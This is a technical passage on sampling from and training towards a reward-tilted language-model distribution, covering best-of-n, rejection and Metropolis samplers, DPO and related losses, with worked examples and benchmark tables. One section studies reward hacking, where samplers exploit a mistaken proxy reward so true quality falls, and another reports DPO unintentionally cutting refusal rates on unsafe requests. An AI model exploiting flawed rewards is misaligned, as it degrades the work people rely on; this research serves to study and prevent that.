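For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most ε whenever β ≥ 1/log(1 + 4nε). With ε = 0.1, β can be as low as 0.50 for 16 draws and 0.17 for 1,000, so a much larger batch allows only a modest increase in tilt.

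A small case contradicts Verdun and colleagues' further argument that the 1/n rate can't be improved in general. It has two responses with reference probability 1/2 each and weights 1 and 2. KL(π*‖π_n) is 0.0146 nats at n = 2, 0.0035 at n = 4 and 0.0008 at n = 8, so it falls by a factor of about four each time n doubles. The 1/n bound is still valid, but it is loose when n is large.

### How far soft best-of-n moves from the reference policy

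Someone deploying the sampler may care less about closeness to π* than about how far the outputs drift from the reference policy. Phan and colleagues settled this in October 2026 with two inequalities that hold for every n, with no limit on the rewards as long as KL(π*‖π_ref) is finite:

KL(π_n‖π_ref) ≤ KL(π*‖π_ref),

KL(π_n‖π_ref) ≤ E[D̂] < KL(π*‖π_ref) + log 2.

Here D̂ is the entropy-based KL estimate from the earlier list of diagnostics, which also gives the log 2 bound on its excess. The first inequality means that sampling from a finite batch never produces more drift than β implies. The second gives a limit that we can estimate from the weights alone. For 16 draws in the example, the values are 1.30 nats for the sampler, 1.66 for E[D̂] and 4.22 for the tilted distribution.

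An earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues uses only the range of the rewards, so it is the same whether the reward favours common responses or rare ones. For rewards between 0 and R, the bound is log[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^{−R/β})], which is 2.77 nats in the example and approaches R/β = 10 as n grows.

To lower-bound the sampler's divergence, Phan and colleagues take a returned response y, draw fresh companions for it, and compute n times y's share of the total weight. Averaging this number over many sets of companions gives an estimate of π_n(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The logarithm of that estimate, averaged over returned responses, is in expectation no greater than the true divergence.

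The tests use toy distributions rather than language models. The first has only eight possible outcomes, so π_n can be computed exactly. E[D̂] closely tracked its divergence for four reward profiles, which ranged from favouring likely outcomes to favouring rare ones. In the second test, on discretised normal distributions, averaging D̂ over 16 batches gave a reliable upper bound, and the average over 64 batches was very close to the expectation.

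But a small KL from the reference policy is not evidence that the sampling is accurate. In the example, the KL is small because most batches never contain C.

### Ordinary best-of-n

As β goes to zero, the selection probabilities concentrate on the highest reward in the batch, and soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the best. Only n then controls how far the output distribution moves from the reference policy, and its KL divergence from that policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Verdun and colleagues note that earlier papers treated this formula as exact, and that later proofs showed it to be an upper bound. The bound is exact when rewards are continuous and ties never happen. In the example, where ties are common, the formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, but the actual value is 1.44.

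Best-of-n can coincide with a tilted distribution at a positive β. Let u be the quantile of a response's reward under the reference policy, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^{n−1}, and tilting gives a density proportional to exp(r(u)/β). The two agree exactly when

r(u) = b + β(n − 1) log u

for some maximum reward b. In other words, the shortfall b − r must have an exponential distribution, and β is then the mean shortfall divided by n − 1. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case of exact agreement when rewards are distinct. With d equally likely responses and the same reward formula, the divergence between the two distributions is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

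They also prove a result for long texts, assuming that the reference policy is a Markov chain over m tokens and the reward adds up over neighbouring tokens. If n = exp(mδ), the per-token divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution with a KL budget of mδ goes to zero as m grows. The total divergence may still grow, however, and at δ = 0.1 a text of 100 tokens already requires about 22,000 draws.

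In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) derive an approximate β equivalent to best-of-n sampling for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, under what they call strong assumptions. Their formula gives about 0.62σ for n = 16 and 0.32σ for n = 1,000. Reaching 0.1σ would take roughly 10^23 draws. The two methods match mainly in mean reward, because tilting leaves the spread of normal rewards unchanged, while the best of 1,000 draws has a standard deviation of only about 0.35σ. At the same mean reward of 3.24σ, the KL divergence is 5.91 nats for best-of-1,000 and 5.25 nats for the tilted distribution.

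The match can be worse when there are few distinct rewards. Verdun and colleagues plot reward against KL for three responses with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n falls well short of the best attainable trade-off until n is about 50, while soft best-of-n comes close to it at every n if β is large enough.

Randomising the number of draws also helps. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses Best-of-Poisson, which takes the best of 1 + N draws, where N is Poisson with mean μ. Its output has density (1 + μu)e^{μ(u−1)} at quantile u. If the reward is the quantile itself, the tilted density is exponential in u, and the paper finds that the KL gap between the two distributions at equal mean reward is negligible.

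### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling returns exact draws from π*, but it requires an upper limit r_max on the reward:

1. Draw y from the reference policy.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β).
3. If it is rejected, start again.

The probability of drawing and accepting y in one attempt is π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β) · exp(−r_max/β). The last factor is the same for every response, so accepted responses follow π* exactly, and repeating until acceptance does the normalising. Summing over y gives the acceptance rate,

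a = Z(x) / exp(r_max/β).

If some response attains r_max, the expected number of draws, 1/a, is the coverage coefficient from the complexity results. At β = 0.2 in the example, a = 234.5/22,026 ≈ 1.1%, so one accepted response takes about 94 draws on average. With a budget of 16 draws, there is an 84% chance that none is accepted, and a 95% chance of at least one acceptance requires 280 draws. With 0/1 rewards and small β, the acceptance rate is close to the pass rate p, so rejection sampling amounts to drawing responses until one is correct.

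In practice r_max is often a guess. If the guess is too high by g, the output is still exact, but the acceptance rate falls by a factor of e^{g/β}. In the example, guessing 3 instead of 2 cuts the rate to about one in 14,000.

Guessing too low is more dangerous. The formula then gives acceptance probabilities above 1 for the best responses. Code that caps these at 1 treats every score above the guess as equal to the guess, so it samples from the tilted distribution for a different reward. With a guess of 1, the procedure accepts every B and C, and its output is 5.7% A, 84.9% B and 9.4% C. The acceptance rate rises to 10.6%, which looks like an improvement.

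Setting r_max to the highest reward in a pilot batch is likely to cause this error, since 85% of pilot batches of 16 contain no C. Using a known maximum reward, such as 1 for a pass/fail check, avoids it. If a learned reward model has no hard upper limit, r_max has to be guessed, and any observed reward above the guess means that earlier outputs came from the wrong distribution.

### Metropolis sampling

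Metropolis sampling, also called Metropolis–Hastings in its general form, needs no upper limit. It builds a chain of responses, each obtained by proposing a change to the last one. From the current response y, draw a proposal y′ from some distribution q(y′|y) and accept it with probability

min{ 1, [π*(y′|x) q(y|y′)] / [π*(y|x) q(y′|y)] }.

If the proposal is rejected, the chain repeats y. Both π* terms have Z in the denominator, so it cancels. The rule makes the flow of probability from y to y′ equal to the flow back, so a chain that has reached π* stays there. The chain is guaranteed to converge to π* as long as the proposals can reach every response and don't trap the chain in a cycle.

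If each proposal is a fresh response from the reference policy, the reference probabilities also cancel, and the acceptance probability is min{1, exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/β)}. The sampler always accepts a proposal y′ with a higher reward than the current response y, and sometimes accepts one with a lower reward.

The cost reappears in the number of steps. Whatever the current response is, its reward is at most r_max, so the chance of moving to y′ in one step is at least

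π_ref(y′|x) exp((r(x,y′) − r_max)/β) = a · π*(y′|x),

where a is the acceptance rate of rejection sampling. Every step thus behaves as if, with probability a, it replaced the current response by an exact draw from π*. After k steps the total variation distance from π* is at most (1 − a)^k, which takes 280 steps to fall to 5% in the example. The chain runs without r_max, but certifying its convergence this way brings r_max back.

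At β = 0.2, a chain at B accepts a proposed A with probability 0.7% and always accepts a proposed C, but the reference proposes C only once in a hundred steps. The chain can therefore stay at B for dozens of steps and appear to have converged. Failure is easier to notice with rejection sampling, because it returns no sample.

### Regenerating a suffix

Fresh proposals discard everything the current response got right. Faria and Smith keep a prefix instead, in a method called QAlign. From a response of |y| tokens, it picks a cut position uniformly, keeps the tokens before the cut, and lets the reference policy write a new ending. The probability of the shared prefix cancels in the acceptance ratio, and so do the probabilities of the old and new endings, which appear once in π* and once in the proposal. What remains is

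min{ 1, exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/β) · |y|/|y′| }.

The acceptance rule includes the length ratio because the probability of picking a particular cut is 1/|y| for the forward move and 1/|y′| for the reverse move. With equal rewards, the rule accepts a move from 400 tokens to 500 with probability 0.8. Code that omits the ratio samples from a distribution that favours longer responses than π* does. The rule needs no token probabilities, so it also works through an interface that can only continue a given text at temperature 1.

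Suppose, as before, that B and C share a first token and that every response has two tokens. Cutting B after its first token produces C with probability 10% instead of 1%. The table compares 16 draws at β = 0.2, including the chain's starting response.

| Method | A | B | C | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target π* | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | |
| Soft best-of-16 | 22.6% | 62.6% | 14.7% | |
| Best-of-16 | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% | |
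| Rejection, at most 16 draws | 0.1% | 0.9% | 14.8% | 84.3% |
| Metropolis, fresh proposals | 21.0% | 64.3% | 14.8% | |
| Metropolis, new suffix | 42.5% | 32.2% | 25.2% | |

The four methods that draw whole responses all return C about 15% of the time, because 16 independent draws include C about that often. Suffix proposals do better because, like token-level particle methods, they split one rare event into two less rare ones.

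They can also do worse. A uniform cut in a 1,000-token response falls within the first ten tokens only 1% of the time. If a good answer requires a different opening, the chain may revise only the endings for hundreds of steps. Faria and Smith acknowledge that this dependence on the retained prefix limits how fast the chain explores.

### QAlign against best-of-n and voting

Faria and Smith ran QAlign on Tülu3-8B-SFT, an openly documented instruction-following model, with its companion reward model. They drew 1,024 responses per question and set β = 0.5. For questions with a definite answer, QAlign outputs the most common answer in the chain. They compared it with best-of-n, a plain majority vote over reference samples, and a vote weighting each sample in proportion to exp(r/β). They also compared it with a majority vote over samples from a version of the model trained with Rafailov and colleagues'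 direct preference optimisation (DPO). For the open-ended instruction task, IFEval, every voting method instead chose the response most similar to the others.

| Test | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
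| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign beats every other method that uses the untrained model. Its lead over the DPO model comes from MATH500 and TruthfulQA, and it is slightly behind on the other three benchmarks.

The comparison with the weighted vote is the most informative about sampling. That vote is self-normalised importance sampling for the same π*, and the two methods should agree with enough samples. They differ by 26 points on IFEval, so at least one of them was far from its limit after 1,024 samples. The weighted vote also did much worse than the plain vote on IFEval, which would happen if a few large weights dominated.

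Faria and Smith tuned β on 128 GSM8K training samples until the chain accepted about half its proposals, so they chose the target partly to suit the sampler. If each proposal were a fresh sample and rewards were normally distributed, a 50% acceptance rate would correspond to a β slightly above the reward's standard deviation and a KL of only about 0.45 nats. Suffix proposals change the reward less, so the actual tilt may be stronger, but these experiments provide little evidence about strongly tilted targets.

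In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered grade-school mathematics questions with a reward model trained for the task, β = 1 and up to 4,096 samples. On GSM8K, best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a time, but its error rate then began to rise while QAlign's kept falling.

### Using the model's own probability as the reward

The same methods apply without a reward model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the power distribution, proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α. This is a tilted distribution with reward log π_ref(y|x) and β = 1/(α − 1), so their α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. They chose this distribution because reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks seems to concentrate a model on responses to which it already assigned high probability.

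Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/α is not equivalent to sampling from the power distribution. Take α = 4, and suppose the only response starting with token a has probability 0.4, while the two responses starting with token b have probability 0.3 each. The power distribution gives a the weight 0.4⁴ and b the weight 2 × 0.3⁴, so a gets 61%. Low-temperature sampling gives them the weights 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so a gets only 16%. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) attributes the difference to normalisation, which low-temperature sampling applies separately at each token and the power distribution applies once over whole responses.

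Karan and Du build a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, they run ten Metropolis steps, each of which regenerates everything from a random cut to the end of the current text. The proposals come from the base model at temperature 1/4, so their probabilities don't cancel in the acceptance ratio and the method needs access to them. A response of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and N steps per block, requires generating about N·T²/(4B) tokens. For their average response of 679 tokens, this is 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling generates, and this ratio grows in proportion to response length.

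They compare single answers with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning, trained on mathematics problems:

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
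| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500 with the Qwen model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling leads GRPO by 60 points with the Phi model, but GRPO training had made that model worse than its base. Power sampling still beats low temperature in every row of the results table. Accuracy stopped rising after about ten steps per block, but this doesn't show that the chain had reached its target distribution, and Karan and Du warn that the required number of steps can be exponential in the sequence length.

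Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow convergence to choosing cut points uniformly. At most positions the next token is nearly certain, so regenerating from there changes little. Its sampler, which the paper describes as approximate, concentrates its moves near high-entropy tokens and skips predictable blocks. Any rule that picks cut points based on the current text needs a correction like QAlign's length ratio to keep the target distribution unchanged. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with particles. It reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and it matched or beat the Metropolis version in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

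A replication from October 2026 is less encouraging. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) ran the Metropolis sampler with α = 4 on Qwen3-4B-Base, using problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the sampler scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, scored 11.1%. On the 30 problems from 2025, the sampler scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

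Poor convergence might explain this, but so might the target distribution. Language models often assign high probability to repeated text, so even exact samples from the power distribution could contain more repetition.

### When a better sampler gives worse answers

The same problem arises with any proxy reward. Suppose C's reward of 2 is a mistake and its true reward is 0. At β = 0.2, exact sampling from π* gives a mean true reward of 0.057, below the reference policy's 0.09. Soft best-of-16 gives 0.63, because its 16 samples usually don't include C.

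Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this effect. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses, and compare best-of-n with some good policy whose average ratio to the reference, under that policy, is C. Up to constants and a logarithm, the shortfall in true reward is at most

R_max · C/n + √(n ε²).

The first term falls with n because larger batches contain better responses. The second rises because best-of-n can make any response, including an inaccurately scored one, up to n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under best-of-n is at most √n · ε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1 for 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the error does grow with n in some cases and that, even with the best n, the shortfall can be of order ε^{2/3},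 whereas a better algorithm achieves order ε.

That algorithm changes the penalty from KL to χ². The optimum becomes π_ref(y|x) · max{0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β′}, where β′ is the coefficient of the new penalty and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm still needs this normalising constant, but λ is much easier to estimate than the constant under KL because the probability grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. Up to a logarithmic factor, about R_max/β′ draws are enough to solve for λ and then run rejection sampling. In the three-response example with β′ = 0.2, λ is −0.09, C gets a probability of 10%, and rejection sampling accepts one draw in about ten.

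For a fixed β′, the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Huang and colleagues also point out that in some cases the KL-tilted distribution doesn't meet this guarantee at any β. On GSM8K with the openly available OASST reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased for several reference policies. The χ² method did not show this decline.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much the theoretical advantage matters. Block is an author of both papers. They observe that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the χ² method in either quality or number of samples. They then measure performance by win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the output to a reference response, instead of mean true reward, and measure the reward model's error by how often it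 ranks pairs wrongly. By these criteria, best-of-n with a tuned n is optimal, and the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. In both, best-of-n also gets worse when n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant with a different penalty on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, and prove that its win rate does not fall as n grows.

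## Training with objectives in which the constant cancels

Inference-time samplers leave the model unchanged and repeat their search for every prompt. Training a model π_θ towards π* does this computation in advance, and the most widely used training methods never compute Z(x). Z(x) has no effect on the average gradient in policy-gradient methods, and it cancels in methods that compare responses to the same prompt, because it has the same value for each response.

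### Policy gradients

Write h_θ(x,y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for the log-ratio of the model in training. The definition of π* gives

KL(π_θ‖π*) = E_{π_θ}[h_θ(x,y) − r(x,y)/β] + log Z(x).

The last term doesn't depend on θ. Differentiating the divergence gives

∇KL(π_θ‖π*) = E_{π_θ}[ (h_θ − r/β + log Z) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

Here log Z multiplies the average of ∇log π_θ, which statisticians call the score. That average is zero, because

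E_{π_θ}[∇log π_θ(y|x)] = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

We can therefore replace log Z with any number that depends only on the prompt. Multiplying the gradient by −β gives the usual update direction, the average of (r − βh_θ − b(x)) ∇log π_θ, where b(x) is called a baseline.

The baseline does affect the noise in the gradient. Suppose that training on the three-response example at β = 0.5 has reached π*. Then r − βh_θ equals β log Z, or 0.374, for every response. With b = 0.374, every sample gives a gradient of exactly zero. With b = 0, individual samples still give nonzero gradients, which cancel only on average. Adding 10 to every reward would then make each gradient about 28 times as large. Rafailov and colleagues likewise note that, with learned rewards, leaving out the normalising term keeps the optimum but can make the gradient too noisy for stable learning. They add that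 some earlier work subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which amounts to a one-sample estimate of the term.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the current policy's return. If the reward includes the KL penalty, this return is J(π_θ), which equals β log Z only at the optimum. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

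The drawback is that the average is over π_θ, which changes with every update. Responses from an older policy μ need the importance weight π_θ/μ, which is the product of the ratios for each token. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.5% higher than μ did, the weight is about 147. PPO clips the ratios to limit this problem, but Zhang points out that clipping biases the update. Some mismatch remains even with fresh samples, because the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

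### Deriving direct preference optimisation

DPO works from a fixed set of comparisons. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model says that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}).

The usual RLHF pipeline fits a reward model to these choices and then runs reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues combine the two stages by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

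r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

When we substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so subtraction removes it. Replacing π* with the trainable model and taking the negative log-likelihood of the annotator's choice gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β[h_θ(x,y⁺) − h_θ(x,y⁻)] ).

In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the log-ratios of C and A under π* are 3.25 and −0.75. Their difference is 4, and multiplying it by β gives 2, the difference in reward. Annotators who follow the preference model would prefer C to A 88% of the time. Computing the loss requires only the probabilities of two stored texts under two models, so training needs no reward model and no sampling.

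The quantity inside σ is the margin, m. A gradient step raises log π_θ(y⁺|x) and lowers log π_θ(y⁻|x) with weight βσ(−m), so pairs that the model orders wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate and produce useless text. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

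The derivation treats a preference as a probability, but most datasets contain a single label for each pair. If C won its only comparison with A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, for any β. The finite margin of 2 is optimal only if the data also include the 12% of comparisons that C should lose, or if the model generalises from similar pairs with the opposite label.

### Rewards that differ only by prompt

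Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same tilted distribution and the same preference probabilities. Preferences therefore cannot be used to determine a prompt's overall reward level, which DPO doesn't need.

The DPO paper also proves that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref) for a proper distribution π. This member is r − β log Z, and its partition function is 1. In the example at β = 0.5, it gives A, B and C the rewards −0.374, 0.626 and 1.626. With these rewards, the weights π_ref exp(r/β) are 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, which sum to 1. A language model's probabilities always sum to 1, so a DPO model can only represent rewards normalised in this way. Z doesn't appear in the loss because the architecture enforces the normalisation.

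### Regressing reward differences

If a reward function is available, turning its scores into preferences throws away information. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the size of the difference instead. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the loss is

( β[h(x,y) − h(x,y′)] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] )².

Their η is 1/β, and they measure the log-ratio h against the previous round's policy π_t rather than a fixed reference. Each round samples y from π_t, takes y′ from π_t or a stored dataset, and solves the regression. An exact solution gives π_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(r/β), so the exponents add up over rounds. Ten exact rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as tilting the original model once at β = 0.1. Getting the π* for a particular β therefore requires either stopping at the right round or keeping the original reference policy in the loss.

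Gao and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one, and that it wastes the samples it clips. They report that REBEL outperforms PPO and DPO on summarisation. Zhang shows that REBEL is the pairwise form of a regression that fits the unknown constant as an intercept.

### Comparing K responses at once

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, extend the comparison to K responses drawn from the reference policy. Their method, EXO, compares two distributions over the set. The target, p_r, consists of the selection probabilities λ_i of soft best-of-n. The model's distribution has the same form, with the log-ratio in place of r/β:

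p_θ(i) = exp(h_θ(x,y_i)) / Σ_j exp(h_θ(x,y_j)).

The loss is KL(p_θ‖p_r). Adding a constant to all the log-ratios or all the rewards changes neither distribution, so Z has no effect. For a set with one copy each of A, B and C at β = 0.5, the probabilities under p_r are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. These differ from the probabilities under π* because the set does not reflect how common each response is. If the model can represent π*, matching p_r on every possible set is enough to reach it, even when K = 2.

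Ji and colleagues prove that, as K grows, the gradient of this loss approaches that of KL(π_θ‖π*), the divergence that policy gradients minimise. They also generalise DPO to K responses, with the cross-entropy between p_r and p_θ as the loss, and show that its gradient approaches that of KL(π*‖π_θ). If the model can represent π*, then π* minimises both divergences. If it can't, minimising the first tends to concentrate probability on some of the good responses, while minimising the second spreads it to cover all of them and can include poor responses in between. The DPO result concerns large K and graded rewards, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary DPO, which uses two responses and one label.

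When only preference labels are available, EXO sets p_r to 1 − ε for the preferred response and ε for the other. The target margin is then log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 4.6 for ε = 0.01, so the loss has a finite optimum even with one label per pair.

Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the results. The table shows win rates in per cent, first against the fine-tuned model they started from and then against the preferred summaries in the dataset.

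| Method | Training signal | Against starting model | Against preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference labels | 57.0 | 30.5 |
| EXO | Preference labels | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| PPO | Reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| DPO, K responses | Reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| EXO, K responses | Reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 |

EXO's lead is large, but both methods used the same hyperparameters, which may suit one better than the other. A separate test on film reviews fits the theory better. At a given KL, DPO's reward rose when it moved from preference pairs to K = 4 with rewards, then fell at K = 8. EXO's results began to converge as K grew.

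### What a comparison discards

All these comparison losses need at least two responses to the same prompt, so they cannot be used on logs in which users rated a single answer. Generating multiple responses also takes a lot of time and compute when each one is an agent's episode lasting many minutes.

Objectives in which the constant cancels also discard information about quality. DPO keeps only the order of the two responses, while REBEL and EXO keep the differences between rewards but not their level. With 0/1 rewards and a pass rate of 10%, 81% of pairs contain two wrong responses, 1% contain two correct ones, and 18% contain one of each. Given two correct responses, REBEL only trains their log-ratios to be equal. At β = 0.5, Z is 1.64 for this prompt, so each correct response should become about 4.5 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A method that uses the value of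 Z could train towards that ratio with one correct response.

### Why both probabilities can fall

If the preferred and rejected responses have log-ratios of +1 and −1, the difference is 2. Log-ratios of −1 and −3 also differ by 2, so DPO, REBEL and EXO assign the same loss in both cases. In the first case, the preferred response becomes 2.7 times as likely as it was. In the second, its probability falls to 37% of its original value, and the lost probability moves to responses outside the pair. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination.

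The second solution can be much worse. Suppose the data for the three-response example contain only B and C, and take β = 0.5. The correct log-ratio difference between C and B is 2, and π* has this difference and a score J of 0.374. A policy with log-ratios of −3 for B and −1 for C has the same difference, but it gives A a probability of 99.2%. Its mean reward is about 0.012, compared with 0.11 for the reference policy, and its J is −0.028.

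*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, by Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), gives a further reason why DPO's loss permits this. The KL penalty is a sum of π_ref·t log t over all responses, where t = π_θ/π_ref. They prove that a penalty summed only over responses in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. Because t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, this partial penalty is smallest when each response in the dataset has about 37% of its reference probability, and moving the remaining probability to responses outside the dataset adds no penalty. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimum under the partial penalty gives the responses in the dataset at most 37% of their reference probability.

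Some decline in the likelihood of preferred responses is correct, however. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO must reduce this likelihood because the expected log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, E_{π_ref}[h_θ] = −KL(π_ref‖π_θ). The identity does imply that reference samples lose log-probability on average under any policy that differs from π_ref, including π*. But preferred responses are a better-than-average selection of those samples, so their average can fall but need not. Suppose that A stands for a large family of paraphrases and that annotators compare random pairs of reference responses. At β = 0.5, moving exactly to π* lowers the average log-probability of preferred responses by 0.42 nats and that of rejected responses by 0.63. The preferred average falls because most preferred responses are A's that beat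 other A's, and π* makes A less likely. A falling average is therefore weak evidence of failure, unless the fall is large or the probability goes to bad responses.

### Evidence from training runs

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the log-probability of preferred responses. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

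In their simplest experiment, the prompt contains a statement and the model says in one token whether it agrees. After fine-tuning each model on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
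| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes"; "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row has the largest fall, which is harmless. In the other rows, training the model to prefer one of two similar answers also made the opposite answer more likely.

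In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they drew two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both were of the same type, they used a reward model to rank them. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on the test requests. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

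Later papers report falling likelihoods in other settings:

- *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless dialogue. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of rejected ones from −258.9 to −436.9.
- *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the preferred log-probability in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct first rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one fell throughout.
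- *ACPO* (2026) observed the same rise and decline in vision-language models, with the decline starting after about 1,000 steps.
- Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs at β = 0.01. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in every later epoch. DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four.

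A thousand epochs on 100 pairs is far from normal practice, but the 61-nat fall in the GPT-2 run is also much larger than the tilted distribution would usually require. At β = 0.1, that fall would be correct only if the preferred responses had rewards about 6.1 below β log Z.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, and infer that displacement may often be benign in that setting.

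### Where the probability goes

A language model computes a hidden vector from the text so far, scores each possible next token z by the dot product of the hidden vector with a vector W_z for that token, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. When y⁺ and y⁻ are single tokens, the softmax normaliser cancels from log π_θ(y⁺|x) − log π_θ(y⁻|x), just as Z does. A DPO step therefore moves the hidden vector in the direction W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}, which changes the score of every token z by an amount proportional to W_z·(W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}).

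In a made-up example, "No" has the vector (2, 1), "Never" has (3, 0) and "Yes" has (−2, 1). The training direction is (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). A unit step lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, which widens the gap between the two trained tokens by 2, as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 3. Subtracting the vectors removes the meaning that "No" and "Never" share and leaves a direction that points towards the opposite answer.

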